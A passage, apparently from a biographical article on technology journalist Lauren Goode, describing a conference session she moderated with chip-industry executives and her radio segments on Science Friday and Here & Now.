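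That argument is plausible, but it also suits a company selling a new kind of AI computer, and a good interviewer would have asked Liang how his costs compared with Nvidia's. Goode's session, on a smaller stage, also competed for its audience with HumanX's *The Infrastructure Behind the AI Boom*, a discussion of the same problem that started on the main stage five minutes later.

AMD and SambaNova compete with Nvidia, and Micron sells it memory. Goode therefore had a chance to question Huang's rivals and one of his suppliers roughly seven months before she returned to the podcast to discuss his resignation.

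### Radio

Goode's radio work goes back to her time as a reviewer at Re/code, when she appeared in three segments of Science Friday. In the longest, at just under 12 minutes, she picked the best technology at the 2015 Consumer Electronics Show, the industry's annual fair in Las Vegas. Her picks included smart mirrors, self-driving cars and home security devices.

Another segment covered diet-coaching apps. Users described or photographed their meals, and professionals or other users replied with advice on eating better. In the third, "How the Apple Watch Measures Up", she had about seven minutes to discuss a product she had assessed in two articles.

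Her 2021 interview on "Here & Now" was about her essay on the cancelled wedding rather than a new device.
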